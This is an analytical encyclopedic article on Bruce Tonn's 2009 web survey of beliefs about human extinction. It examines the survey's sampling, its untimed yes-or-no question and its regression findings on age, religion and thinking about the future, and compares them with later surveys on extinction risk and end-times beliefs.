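# Bruce Tonn's 2009 survey of beliefs about human extinction

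## Who ran the survey, who answered it and what it asked

In *Beliefs about human extinction* (2009), Bruce Tonn, a policy scholar at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, examined how many people think the human species will become extinct, and which people think so. The article appeared in *Futures*, a journal of long-range studies, and is based on a web survey in which almost 600 people answered a long list of questions about the future. About 45% of them said that humankind will become extinct. Human extinction means the end of the species, so a collapse of civilisation that left scattered people alive would not count. A religious end of the world would not count either.

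Studies of this kind were still rare some years later. In *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, Randle and Eckersley (2015) found little recent research on how the public sees the risk of extinction or of civilisation's collapse. Tonn's survey was the first study they described.

### Bruce Tonn and the special issue

By 2009 Tonn had been writing about the very distant future for a decade. Seth Baum's *Bibliography* (2011) of work on global catastrophe lists papers by Tonn in *Futures* from 1999 onwards, including "Transcending oblivion" and "Ensuring the future". Earlier in 2009 *Futures* also published Tonn's *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, which derived an acceptable level of risk from three obligations to later generations. Every version of the calculation gave a level of 10⁻²⁰ (one chance in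 a hundred billion billion) or less. Someone who holds humanity to that standard has reason to find out whether other people expect extinction.

The survey article appeared near the end (pages 766 to 773) of a special issue on human extinction (volume 41, issue 10), which Tonn edited with Donald MacGregor. The issue opens with their introduction, *Are we doomed?* (2009), and covers nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroid collisions. Several of the papers are narrative scenarios of how humanity might end. Tonn and MacGregor's *A singular chain of events* (2009) describes a rapid fall in population that leads to the loss of technology. Environmental changes then overtake the survivors, and the last human dies of asphyxiation by the year 3000. The issue accounts for twelve of the 115 entries in Baum's list, a fair part of a small field, and Tonn wrote or co-wrote four of those twelve.

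The US Department of Energy's record of *Beliefs about Human Extinction* lists Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the department's laboratories, as the research organisation and the department's energy efficiency office as the sponsor. It gives no details of what either contributed. The survey itself was inexpensive and run by email, not a large government study.

### Three papers from one survey

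Tonn had already published on these answers twice, with co-authors. In *Cognitive representations of the future*, Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006) described a web survey on how people think about the future, completed by 572 people from 24 countries, and reported that roughly 45% expected humankind to become extinct. In *Thinking About the Future*, Tonn and Conrad (2007) used the same 572 people's answers to model how thinking about the future, worrying about it and imagining it are related. They date the survey to January to April 2004 and refer readers to the 2006 paper for more of its descriptive statistics.

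The abstract of the 2009 article mentions "almost 600 respondents" and gives no dates, so the link to the 2004 web survey is an inference. It is a safe one, because the subject matter and the 45% figure match, 572 is close to 600, and Randle and Eckersley describe the survey in Tonn's 2009 article as "a 2004 international web survey". The abstract's figure may be rounded, or the later analysis could have included a few people who answered the extinction question but left other parts blank.

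The 45% figure reported in 2006, 2007 and 2009 is the same result each time, so it counts as one piece of evidence. The account below of the recruitment, sample and questionnaire comes from the 2007 paper and, strictly, applies only to its 572 respondents.

### Recruitment

Tonn and Conrad chose a web survey because it was cheap and convenient and could reach people in other countries. They first emailed the survey's address to their regular contacts and to various mailing lists, and asked recipients to pass it along. Anyone with the address could answer, and the youngest respondent was 13. In four months they received 572 completed questionnaires, many from people they did not know, who were two or three contacts removed from them.

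The paper calls the respondents a "network sample of convenience". A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach. In a random sample, researchers draw names by chance from a defined population, so they can estimate how far the answers are likely to differ from that population's. Because the survey link was forwarded, there was no list of names to draw from. The response rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many people saw the message and didn't respond.

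The method was not unusual for its time. In late 2005 the Pew Internet Project emailed a questionnaire about the future of the internet to a selected group of technology thinkers and asked them to forward it to colleagues and friends. According to Pew Research Center (2006), 742 people responded. But Pew was openly canvassing people interested in technology, while Tonn's survey had no target group, which makes it harder to say whom its 572 respondents represent.

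### The sample

Tonn and Conrad report the following make-up.

| Trait | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Sex | 54.3% women, 45.7% men |
| Age | mean 40, median 37, range 13 to 83 |
| Country | 75% United States, 9% Western Europe, 4% Eastern Europe, 12% elsewhere |
| Race or ethnicity | 87.3% white, 3.7% Asian, 3.4% Hispanic, 1.5% Black |
| Education | 44.5% postgraduate degree, 10.2% some postgraduate study, 21.5% college degree |
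| Work | 58.8% full-time, 19.2% students, 6.0% retired |
| Household income | 58.6% middle class, 31.5% upper middle class, 6.9% poor or very poor |
| Religion | 54.7% Christian, 27.2% secular or non-religious, 7.6% pagan or New Age, 4.0% Asian traditional, 2.8% Jewish |

The sample differs most from the general public in education. Three quarters of the respondents had at least a college degree, and more than two in five had a postgraduate degree. This is unsurprising for a survey message that started with the emails of a professor in Tennessee and a survey researcher in Michigan.

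Respondents came from 24 countries, but only a quarter of the 572, or 143 people, came from 23 of them. If they were spread evenly, that would be about six per country, too few to draw conclusions about any of them. Black respondents made up 1.5% of the sample, which is eight or nine people. Pagans and New Age believers outnumbered Jewish respondents and followers of Asian traditions combined. This may be because the survey link was shared on one active mailing list, but there is no way to tell.

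The authors concede that the sample is tilted towards Americans and towards people with high incomes and education, but say it is arguably typical of web users, citing Georgia Tech's long-running surveys. The samples do not match closely. Women were 33.6% of respondents in Georgia Tech's *GVU's 10th WWW User Survey* (1998), against 54.3% in Tonn's sample. That survey's *Education Attainment* table (1998) shows that 26.7% of users in its "expert" category held a master's, doctoral or professional degree, against 44.5% in Tonn's sample. Some of the gap in the share of women may reflect real change, since the web's users changed a good deal between 1998 and 2004, and women were already 48.5% of newcomers in the Georgia Tech survey. Still, figures more than five years old are weak support for a claim about who was online in 2004, and Georgia Tech acknowledged that its sampling method might be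 affecting its results.

### The questionnaire

Most of the questions were about how respondents themselves thought and felt about the future. People said how often they thought about what their lives would be like, and how much they worried about it, for each of seven periods from one day ahead to more than twenty years ahead. They then said how clearly they could imagine the future, and how actively humanity should plan for it, over ten periods from "up to one year" to "over 1000 years". They answered on four-point scales. Tonn and Conrad averaged each person's answers across the periods to get separate scores for thinking, worrying and imagining. Someone who thought often about next week and never about 2050 could therefore get the same score as someone who sometimes thought about both.

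Respondents agreed or disagreed that they had complete control over their futures, that many paths were open to them, that they were optimists, that change was happening too fast for them to control, and that it was happening too fast for humanity to control. Other questions covered how responsibly humankind was dealing with issues including global warming, energy, peace and security, quality of life and new technologies.

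Tonn asked respondents how many years ahead they thought of when they heard the word "future". The median answer was ten years and the mean was just under fifteen.

The extinction question was "Do you believe that humankind will become extinct?" Tonn and Conrad report two codes for the answer, 1 for yes and 2 for no. This format could not distinguish respondents who were sure of extinction from those who thought it barely more likely than not. Probability elicitation, which asks people for a number such as a percentage chance, would have captured that difference.

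More strikingly, the extinction question set no time limit, although the same questionnaire divided the future into seven or ten periods for other purposes. A respondent who expects humans to survive until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable should answer yes, and so should one who expects a nuclear war to kill everyone next year. The 2009 abstract reports estimates of when extinction might come, so Tonn had some way to tell these respondents apart, but not from the yes alone. The question also left "extinct" undefined, so a believer who expects God to end earthly history could reasonably have answered yes or no.

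### The authors' defence of the sample

Tonn and Conrad acknowledge that only people with email and web access could take part, that their own contacts shaped the sample, and that its percentages describe the respondents, not Americans as a whole. They defend the sample on the grounds that the study explored relationships between variables, such as whether people who worry more also think more about the future, and did not try to estimate how common any belief is. They argue that a more representative sample would be "unlikely to alter the statistical findings" for traits that are well represented among the respondents.

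This defence does not support the 45% figure, because the authors say they were not estimating numbers of that kind. It is relevant to the logistic regression in the 2009 article, a statistical model that estimates how each trait changes the odds of a yes answer when the other traits in the model are held fixed.

A sample with far too many graduates can still show roughly how age affects belief in extinction, if age has the same effect among graduates and non-graduates. The survey's sample was also varied enough for comparisons, with roughly 313 Christians, 156 secular people and a wide spread of ages.

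But a skewed sample can distort relationships as well as percentages. For example, the secular respondents may have been mostly academics, which is plausible when the sample starts from a professor's address book. Suppose 60% of academics and 40% of everyone else expect extinction, regardless of religion. If four in five secular respondents but only one in five Protestants were academics, 56% of the secular respondents and 44% of the Protestants would expect extinction. That twelve-point gap would be due entirely to occupation.

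A regression can remove such a gap if it includes the trait that causes it. Education would capture part of that trait and occupation would capture more, but the demographic table in the 2007 paper lists only employment status (full-time, student, retired and so on), so a philosopher and a sales manager who both work full-time are counted together. The paper also does not show how education was divided between the religious groups. The academic explanation is therefore a conjecture that the published tables cannot rule out.

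People's decisions about whether to answer can also bias the results. Suppose the link reaches 1,000 secular people and 1,000 Protestants, and 400 in each group expect extinction. One in ten of the secular people replies, regardless of belief, which gives 40 yes answers out of 100. Among the Protestants, one in ten of those who do not expect extinction replies, but only one in twenty of those who do, perhaps because the view fits poorly with their church. That gives 20 yes answers out of 80, or 25%. The survey would then show a gap of 15 percentage points even though the same share of each group expects extinction. Controlling for other traits would not fix this, because the Protestants who expect extinction but did not reply are missing from the data.

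No one can know whether anything like it happened in 2004, but interest in the subject very probably affected who finished a long questionnaire about the future, and people who are interested in a subject can hold very different beliefs about it from people who aren't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a Harvard event put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50% before the event began, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, along with changes in wording and the time between the surveys.

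Several recent surveys in the United Kingdom seem to have got the link between age and religion wrong, and those are two of the traits that Tonn's 2009 model connects with belief in extinction. The surveys had pointed to a Christian revival among the young. In one of them, by the charity Tearfund, a greater share of younger than older adults planned to attend Christmas services, OSV News reported. In January 2026 Pew Research Center pointed out that these surveys used opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up, and that surveys of randomly selected people show no clear evidence of a revival. The parallel is loose, since people who join a survey panel differ from people who open a link from a friend, but it shows that the authors needed to support their word "unlikely" with an argument, and the 2007 paper does not give one.

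Forwarding also makes the survey's statistical results less reliable. People pass links to people like themselves, so the 572 responses probably came in clusters of friends and colleagues with similar views. Standard significance tests assume that responses are independent. If thirty respondents came from one department or congregation, the survey holds less information than 572 independent responses would, and an association that is barely statistically significant may only reflect who knew whom.

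## How many expected extinction, when, and from what causes

About 45% of the respondents answered yes to the extinction question. Tonn and Conrad give the result as an average of 1.55 on a scale where 1 means yes and 2 means no. If all 572 people answered, about 257 expected extinction and 315 did not. The average is rounded, so the number of yes answers could be anywhere from 255 to 260.

Tonn and Conrad had no strong expectations beforehand, but write that they were surprised by how high the share expecting extinction was. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) describe the same result as a slight majority not thinking that humanity would go extinct. They attribute this to two studies, but the two papers they cite both use the 2004 web survey.

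If Tonn had drawn the 572 people at random from some population, the 45% result would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, for a 95% interval of 41% to 49%. The standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 2.1 points here, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

This margin does not apply to the 2004 web survey, because it measures random variation between random samples and the survey did not select its respondents at random. Recruiting 57,200 people in the same way would have reduced the calculated margin to 0.4 points, but it would not have reduced any bias in who chose to answer. Even a moderate bias could change the figure a lot. If people who expect extinction were twice as likely as others to complete the survey, a result of 45% would mean that only 29% of the population expects extinction. If they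 were half as likely, it would mean that 62% does.

### What a yes or a no could mean

The extinction question had no time horizon. People who answered yes could have been expecting something as alarming as a war this century, or just the death of the Sun in billions of years, which is standard astronomy.

Taken literally, the question is hard to answer with a no, because any fixed risk of extinction, however small, makes extinction almost certain in the end. At a constant risk of 0.1% per century, for example, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting another 100,000 years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting another million. A person who says no might believe that the risk will fall towards zero, perhaps because people will settle other star systems, or that God will not allow extinction. Or the person may have had a nearer future in mind.

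That last reading was probably common, because the median respondent took the word "future" to mean ten years. Many of the 55% may only have meant that humans are not about to die out. On the literal reading, 45% is surprisingly low.

The word "extinct" is also somewhat ambiguous, since a respondent who expects humans to evolve into a different species over a million years could defend either answer. In one survey from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) defined extinction more explicitly, as meaning that "no human being will ever live anymore".

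The missing time horizon probably matters more than the missing definition. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, 6% put the chance of extinction in the next 50 years at 50% or more, and 30% did so for the next 500 years.

### The dates

According to the abstract of *Beliefs about Human Extinction*, many of the respondents who expected extinction thought that humans "could become extinct within 500-1000 years", and others thought it was 5,000 or more years away. The abstract gives no percentages for these groups. Its wording is also loose, since "could" is weaker than "will", and "within 500-1000 years" might mean between 500 and 1,000 years from now or any time up to then.

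Schubert and colleagues report that most of the people who expected extinction placed it at least 500 years ahead. At most 128 of those 257 people, or 22% of the whole sample, can therefore have given an earlier date.

Very few respondents expected extinction soon. Coleman and colleagues mention an earlier study, almost certainly Tonn's, in which only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less. They cite it as number 39, which in their reference list is a book on how people answer surveys. But the citation numbers in this part of the article are one too low, as those for an experimental technique a little further on also show, and entry 40 is Tonn's 2009 article.

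Coleman and colleagues do not make clear whether the 3.1% is a share of all respondents or only of those who said yes. It could be either, because 18 out of 572 and 8 out of 257 both round to 3.1%. Either way, no more than about 18 people expected extinction within a century.

With no time limit in the question, 45% of the sample expected extinction. Counting only the people who named a date within a given period, the share would have been at most about 3% for the next 100 years and no more than 22% for the next 500. These estimates are rough, because people may answer differently when the question gives a date than when they have to supply their own.

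A respondent who named a distant date, such as the year 3000, could consistently have thought that the risk of extinction in their own lifetime was serious. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that humans will be extinct within 1,000 years, and that the risk is the same in every century. The chance of extinction in the next 100 years is then 1 − 0.5^(100/1000), or 6.7%. If the even chance is within 500 years, it is 12.9%, and if within 5,000 years, 1.4%. Few respondents are likely to have reasoned like this. Asking for probabilities would have shown whether those who named distant dates also saw a serious risk in their own lifetime.

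The dates probably don't reflect precise beliefs. The abstract's figures of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 are round numbers, and respondents reported that they could imagine the future clearly only up to two to five years ahead, and much less clearly by ten to twenty. For many, "a thousand years" may have meant "a very long time from now".

### Causes, technology and AI

Respondents' views on what would cause extinction are much less clear. Neither the 2009 abstract nor the 2007 paper reports a question about causes, a probability of extinction, or a question about AI.

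Tonn may have asked about causes even though the 2007 paper reports no answers about them. That paper gives results only for respondents' demographic traits and the variables in its statistical models. For example, it leaves out the dates of extinction, which respondents must have given because the 2009 abstract reports them. Answers about causes could be missing for the same reason.

A yes answer alone does not show what a respondent thought would cause extinction, whether technology or something else. It would have been easy to ask directly, as Rethink Priorities (2024) did when it asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things they thought most likely to lead to extinction in the next 100 years.

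The nearest thing in the 2007 paper is a set of ratings. Respondents judged how responsibly humankind was dealing with various issues, on a scale from 1 (very responsibly) to 4 (not at all responsibly), with a midpoint of 2.5.

| Issue | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.80 | 3 |
| Global warming | 2.73 | 3 |
| Peace and security | 2.58 | 3 |
| Quality of life | 2.42 | 2 |
| New technologies | 2.08 | 2 |

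New technologies had the best rating of the five. Their rating was 0.72 points better than energy's, a large gap given standard deviations of 0.82 for technology and 0.92 for energy. Tonn and Conrad conclude that respondents generally thought humanity was dealing responsibly with new technology.

This is weak evidence that dangerous technology was not these people's main worry in early 2004. Someone can believe that humanity handles technology responsibly on the whole and still expect technology to cause extinction, because one failure would be enough. The item as printed in the paper also does not name any technologies, so one respondent may have been thinking of mobile phones and another of genetically modified crops. The averages are for the whole sample, and the paper does not show whether people who expected extinction rated technology worse than those who did not.

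Similarly, the poor ratings for energy and global warming suggest that respondents were unhappy with how humanity was treating the environment, not that they expected this to kill everyone.

At least half of the respondents disagreed that change was happening too fast for humanity to control. The mean response was 2.70 and the median was 3, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 4 (strong disagreement). This contradicts Tonn and Conrad's statement that respondents believed change was too fast for humanity to control. Respondents disagreed more firmly that change was too fast for them personally to control (mean 2.98).

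Most respondents agreed that humankind's future would be radically different from the present (mean 1.99), but the typical respondent did not think the changes were out of control. This does not look much like a fear of runaway technology, though the items were about change in general, and technology is only one source of it.

### The scenarios in the special issue

The special issue that carried Tonn's article describes causes of extinction in detail, but they come from researchers' scenarios, not from the survey's respondents, who had answered five years earlier.

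A scenario also differs from a belief. Its writers follow one chain of events to the end, and they need not think it the most likely one. In *Human extinction scenario frameworks*, Lopes and colleagues (2009) justify writing scenarios by arguing that exploring what could threaten life on Earth helps people prepare and change course in time.

In Tonn and MacGregor's scenario, technology is mainly a protection that people lose, which leaves the survivors unprepared for later environmental changes. The abstract does not specify what causes the initial fall in population. The scenario ends in the year 3000, close to the far end of the 500 to 1,000 years that many respondents gave, but this does not make either more credible, because the date was chosen for a story and the respondents were guessing.

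*The seventh mass extinction* (Carpenter and Bishop, 2009) gives technology a larger role. Its scenario begins in 2010 with global warming, which leads to famine, flooding and wars over resources. A new world order and a rise in terrorism then lead to the release of a series of deadly genetically engineered organisms. Finally, an impact from space causes earthquakes, tsunamis, more famine and eventually glaciation. Humans and other species die out by about 2080, far sooner than nearly all of Tonn's respondents expected.

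Morgan (2009), in *World on fire*, describes two ways industrial civilisation might destroy itself through its technology, possibly causing human extinction. One is runaway climate change. The other is nuclear war, fought with tens of thousands of weapons and made more likely by automated "launch on warning" systems. Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed, so people have little time to check whether the warning is false.

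None of these three abstracts mentions AI. The alert systems in Morgan's abstract come closest, but it describes them only as automated and presents them as part of the nuclear threat.

Randle and Eckersley cite Tonn and MacGregor, along with four other works, for a list of threats to humanity that includes "runaway technological change", a phrase broad enough to cover AI. But they cite all five works together for the whole list, which also includes pandemics, population growth and economic collapse, so the citation is not evidence that Tonn and MacGregor wrote about AI, let alone that the people who answered yes in 2004 had AI in mind.

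## Which respondents expected extinction

Some groups of respondents expected extinction more often than others. In *Beliefs about Human Extinction*, Tonn looked for these groups using logistic regression, a method suited to yes-or-no answers.

### How logistic regression works

A logistic regression estimates the probability *p* that a person says yes from that person's traits. Simply adding up the effects of the traits could give an impossible probability, such as 120%. The model therefore uses the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and takes their natural logarithm, which can be any number. UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* gives the equation:

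log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each *x* is a trait. Age might be measured in years, and religion might be coded as 1 for a secular person and 0 for a Protestant. β₀ is the log-odds for someone whose traits are all zero. Each of the other βs is a coefficient, the change in the log-odds when that trait rises by one unit and the other traits in the model stay the same. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds when the trait rises by one unit.

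As an invented example, suppose 40% of Protestants expect extinction and the coefficient for being secular is 0.69. The Protestants' odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The odds ratio is *e*^0.69, or about 2, so secular people who match the Protestants on every other trait have odds of 1.33. Dividing those odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 1.33/2.33, or 57%.

Doubling the odds raises the probability from 40% to 57%, not 80%. If only 10% of the Protestants had expected extinction, the same odds ratio would have given 18% for the secular group. In *The odds are it's wrong*, Voas and Watt (2024) warn that researchers often misread an odds ratio of 2 as "twice as likely". They cite a review of 151 medical studies, 39 of which treated odds ratios as ratios of probabilities without justification.

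### The 2009 model

Tonn found that secular respondents were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. Respondents were also more likely to expect it if they were older, believed that humans have little control over their future, thought about the future more, or were better able to imagine it.

The abstract gives only the direction of each association, without coefficients or odds ratios, so it doesn't show whether religion mattered more than age or how large the gap was between secular people and Protestants.

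The abstract does not mention Catholics or any other group, so the religious comparison is also narrower than it may look. Tonn and colleagues had written in 2006 that Christians "do not believe that we will become extinct", but this can only describe a tendency. About 259 of the 572 respondents were not Christians. If no Christian had expected extinction, nearly all of those 259 would have had to expect it for the overall figure to reach 45%. A split of 35% among Christians and 57% among everyone else would also give 45%, and is much more plausible.

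The association with control is the least surprising, because someone who thinks humans can control their future will probably expect them to avoid extinction. Of the questionnaire's statements about control, the one about humanity best fits the abstract's wording.

In the 2007 paper, Tonn and Conrad found that older respondents thought about the future less often, scoring about 0.18 points lower on the four-point scale for every thirty years of age. People who thought about the future less were also less likely to expect extinction. However, once the model controlled for how often people thought about the future, older respondents leaned towards expecting extinction.

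The raw answers may have shown a smaller age gap than the model did, or none. Statisticians call it suppression when an association appears only after a third variable is added to the analysis. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (2019) describes a case in which a treatment appears unrelated to deaths until the analysis accounts for sex.

### A conflict over imagination

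The finding about imagination conflicts with the 2007 paper, although both use the 2004 web survey. Tonn and Conrad jointly estimated three linked equations, for thinking, worrying and imagining. Respondents' answers about extinction helped to predict two of these three scores.

| Score | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 4 | Coefficient for the extinction answer (1 = yes, 2 = no) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
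| Thinking about the future | very frequently | not at all frequently | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Imagining the future | very clearly | not at all clearly | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Lower scores mean that respondents thought about the future more often or imagined it more clearly. The extinction variable is one point higher for respondents who answered no than for those who answered yes. In the first row, answering no adds 0.11 to the thinking score, so people who expected extinction thought about the future more often than those who did not. In the second row, it subtracts 0.08 from the imagining score, so people who expected extinction imagined the future less clearly.

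The first result fits the 2009 model, but the second contradicts it. Tonn and Conrad called the combination of more thinking and less clear imagining somewhat paradoxical.

The simplest explanation is that the 2007 result is weak. Its p-value, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no association, is 0.07, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. This implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to just above zero. The models were also re-estimated after highly non-significant variables were dropped and others were tried, which tends to make the surviving p-values too low.

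The −0.08 coefficient compares people who think and worry about the future equally often. But people who expected extinction thought about the future more, and in the 2007 model, people who think about it more also imagine it more clearly. Solving the three linked equations together with the published coefficients accounts for this and shrinks the gap in imagining from 0.08 to about 0.03 points. That is about 7% of a standard deviation, so the two groups imagined the future about equally clearly.

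The two models may also have used different control variables, the other traits a model holds fixed. The 2007 imagining equation included optimism, ratings of how humanity was handling several problems, marital status and citizenship, none of which the 2009 abstract mentions.

Leaving out optimism would probably not explain the conflict. Optimists imagined the future more clearly and were presumably less inclined to predict extinction. A model without optimism should therefore make people who imagined the future clearly look less likely to expect extinction, which is the opposite of what Tonn reported in 2009.

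Leaving out the global warming rating could help explain this result. In 2007, people who thought humanity was handling warming irresponsibly imagined the future more clearly (−0.09, p = 0.006). If they were also more likely to expect extinction, some of that difference would appear as an effect of imagination in a model without the rating.

Tonn may also have measured imagination differently in 2009. The 2007 score was an average over near and distant periods. Expecting extinction may be much more closely related to being able to picture the year 3000 than to being able to picture next year, so a score based on the distant periods could give a different result. Someone may also have misread the sign of a result in 2009 because of the direction in which the scales run.

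The coefficient table and variable definitions in the 2009 article should show which controls and which measure Tonn used, and whether the coefficient's sign matches the text. Testing whether the conflict disappears when both models use the same controls would require the original data. For now, the link between expecting extinction and thinking about the future has better support than the link with imagination, which is too unstable to rely on. The link with thinking about the future appears in both models, though both draw on the same survey.

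### Why these associations do not show causes

Using the same survey, the 2007 paper treated people's answers about extinction as one predictor of how much they thought about the future, and the 2009 paper did the reverse. Both are valid as descriptions, but people answered the survey only once, so it cannot show which came first. Thinking about the future might lead people to expect extinction, or expecting extinction might make them think about the future. An interest in science could also encourage both.

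Older respondents may have expected extinction because of their age or because of when they grew up, and a single survey cannot separate the two. A respondent who was 60 in 2004, for example, had been about 18 during the Cuban missile crisis. A 2013 survey found the opposite age pattern, another reason not to treat the result as a general effect of ageing.

Even if the list of influences were correct, each coefficient would not necessarily measure a causal effect. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026) describes the "Table 2 fallacy", a term Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland introduced in 2013 for the mistake of reading every coefficient in one model as the separate effect of its variable. This is a mistake because a control that is right for one variable can be wrong for another.

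Tonn and Conrad suggest that religion gives people a story about the future, which may help them imagine it. If so, and if imagination affects belief in extinction, controlling for imagination removes part of religion's effect. The coefficient for being secular would then capture only the part that does not operate through imagination.

### Protestants and the end of the world

In Tonn's survey, Protestants were less likely than secular people to expect extinction, even though many Protestants expect the world to end. In a Pew Research Center survey published in December 2022, 55% of Protestants agreed that "we are living in the end times", compared with 23% of people with no religious affiliation. Pew surveyed 10,156 adults from a panel recruited through random sampling of addresses, so this gap is much better established than any finding in Tonn's survey.

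The two results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. Many Christians believe the end times involve Jesus returning to Earth, and 92% of evangelical Protestants told Pew that he would return someday. If people go on living under a new order after he returns, the human species has not died out. A Protestant who expects this within ten years can therefore answer yes to Pew's question about the end times and no to Tonn's question about extinction.

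A secular person can just as consistently give the reverse answers. Someone who expects humans to die out in 5,000 years, as some of Tonn's respondents did, has no reason to think the end times have begun.

Other believers may answer no because they think God would not allow humanity to be destroyed. A 2015 commentary from IEET, a technology think tank, describes how US congressman John Shimkus dismissed fears about global warming at a 2009 hearing by citing God's promise to Noah never again to destroy the earth by flood. That promise covers only floods, but someone who trusts God to protect humanity from any threat would have a reason to answer no.

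More recent research measures these beliefs separately. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies and then gave it to 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and non-religious people. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, the questionnaire measures five beliefs about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will, how much personal control people feel they have over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

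Religious and non-religious people were divided over belief in a divine cause but not a human one, since both generally agreed that humans play an important role in the fate of the species. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, reports that evangelicals and Muslims scored highest on belief in a divine cause and non-religious people scored very low. The two religious groups also tended to see the end more positively, as a step towards something better.

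No more than about 3% of Tonn's respondents expected human extinction within a century, whereas about a third of participants in a survey roughly two decades later thought the world would end in their lifetime. The samples and dates differ, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explained that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean a collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia.

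Older people in Tonn's survey were more likely to expect extinction, whereas in the study by Billet and colleagues, belief in the end of the world generally declined with age, except among evangelicals and Muslims.

In two studies by Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than people who did not. In three further studies, thoughts of symbolic immortality, meaning living on through things such as one's descendants or work, made soul believers more resistant to such predictions. Accepting an article is not the same as expecting extinction unprompted, but these results count against any simple rule that people who believe in an afterlife do not expect extinction.

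It is also unclear how many of Tonn's Protestant respondents believed in the end times. In Pew's survey, 63% of evangelicals and 76% of Protestants in historically Black churches thought humanity was living in the end times, but 65% of mainline Protestants did not. College graduates were less likely than other Americans to think so, and they made up three quarters of Tonn's sample. If most of the Protestants who answered in 2004 were mainline graduates, many may have said humans would not become extinct for reasons unrelated to prophecy.

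## How later surveys asked about extinction and about AI

Later researchers asked about extinction by a set date, and usually asked for a number instead of a yes or no. Their figures are very different from Tonn's 45% and also seem to disagree with each other. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers worded the question, which answers they allowed, and whether they reported a mean or a median.

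### The chance of extinction within a century

In January and February 2013, Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They asked how likely it was that humans would "be wiped out" in the next 100 years, and 24% put the chance at 50% or more. The share was 54% for the end of "our existing way of life", which shows that many respondents distinguished between collapse and extinction.

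Americans were the most pessimistic about extinction (30% gave it at least an even chance) and Britons the least (19%). The youngest group, born from 1978 to 1993, were twice as likely to give it at least an even chance as people born in 1945 or earlier (28% to 14%). In Tonn's model, however, belief in extinction rose with age. Both findings can be true, because an older person may think that humanity will die out eventually but not within 100 years. Tonn's model also held other traits fixed, while these percentages are raw.

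The 2013 survey also gives a different impression of religion. Among people who gave extinction at least an even chance, 58% agreed that the world faces "a final conflict between good and evil", compared with 29% of everyone else. Some people in the first group may have been thinking of a religious end of the world. Randle and Eckersley themselves doubt that respondents had carefully assessed the risk, and think the answers more likely reflect a general fear and uncertainty about the future.

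In the 2018 online study of 395 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. For 100 years, 13% of participants gave a figure of 50% or more, about half the share in the 2013 survey. Estimates did not differ significantly between participants who read that humans would "go extinct" and those who read that they would "be wiped out", so the choice of verb probably does not explain why the 2013 figures were higher.

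Coleman and colleagues surveyed several groups between 2022 and 2024. Two groups of Americans, 185 people in July 2022 and 251 in March 2024, each gave a median of 5% for the next 100 years. In February 2023, 143 people in China gave a median of 15%. The researchers had expected a lower figure in China. The difference between the countries was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10), but samples this small can easily miss a real difference. The Chinese figure also covered a shorter period, because the question was about "this century", which had less than 80 years left.

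| Survey | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, four countries | next 100 years | 20% or lower | 25% |
| 2018, United States | next 100 years | 5% | 16% |
| 2022, United States | next 100 years | 5% | 20.1% |
| 2023, China | this century | 15% | 22.5% |
| 2023, United States | this century | 12% | 24.1% |
| 2024, United States | next 100 years | 5% | 15.4% |

Randle and Eckersley do not report a median, but 61% of their respondents chose a figure below 30% on a scale with steps of ten points, so the median was at most 20%. The 2023 American figures come from the control group of an experiment by Coleman and colleagues.

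The means are much closer together than the medians. In every survey a minority gave very high figures, which pulled up the mean but barely moved the median. The mean fell from 25% in 2013 to 15.4% in 2024, and the 2023 mean for the United States was almost as high as the one from 2013. Comparing the 2013 mean with the 2024 median of 5% would exaggerate the fall in worry about extinction.

Some of those very high figures may not reflect what respondents believe. All six groups came from online panels or marketplaces that people sign up to, and such samples can badly overstate how common rare opinions are. For this reason, Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) leaves opt-in polls out of its comparison of AI surveys. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, against 3% when Pew Research Center asked its randomly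 recruited panel the same question. If a few respondents in every hundred click carelessly or as a joke, they will add to the share who call extinction likely.

### Why 45% and 5% need not conflict

Assuming a constant risk, as in the earlier calculation from Tonn's dates, also helps to reconcile his 45% with these medians. For example, an even chance of extinction within 750 years, the middle of the range that many of his respondents named, implies a risk of about 9% per century. Someone who answered yes in 2004 could therefore have given a single-digit figure for the next 100 years.

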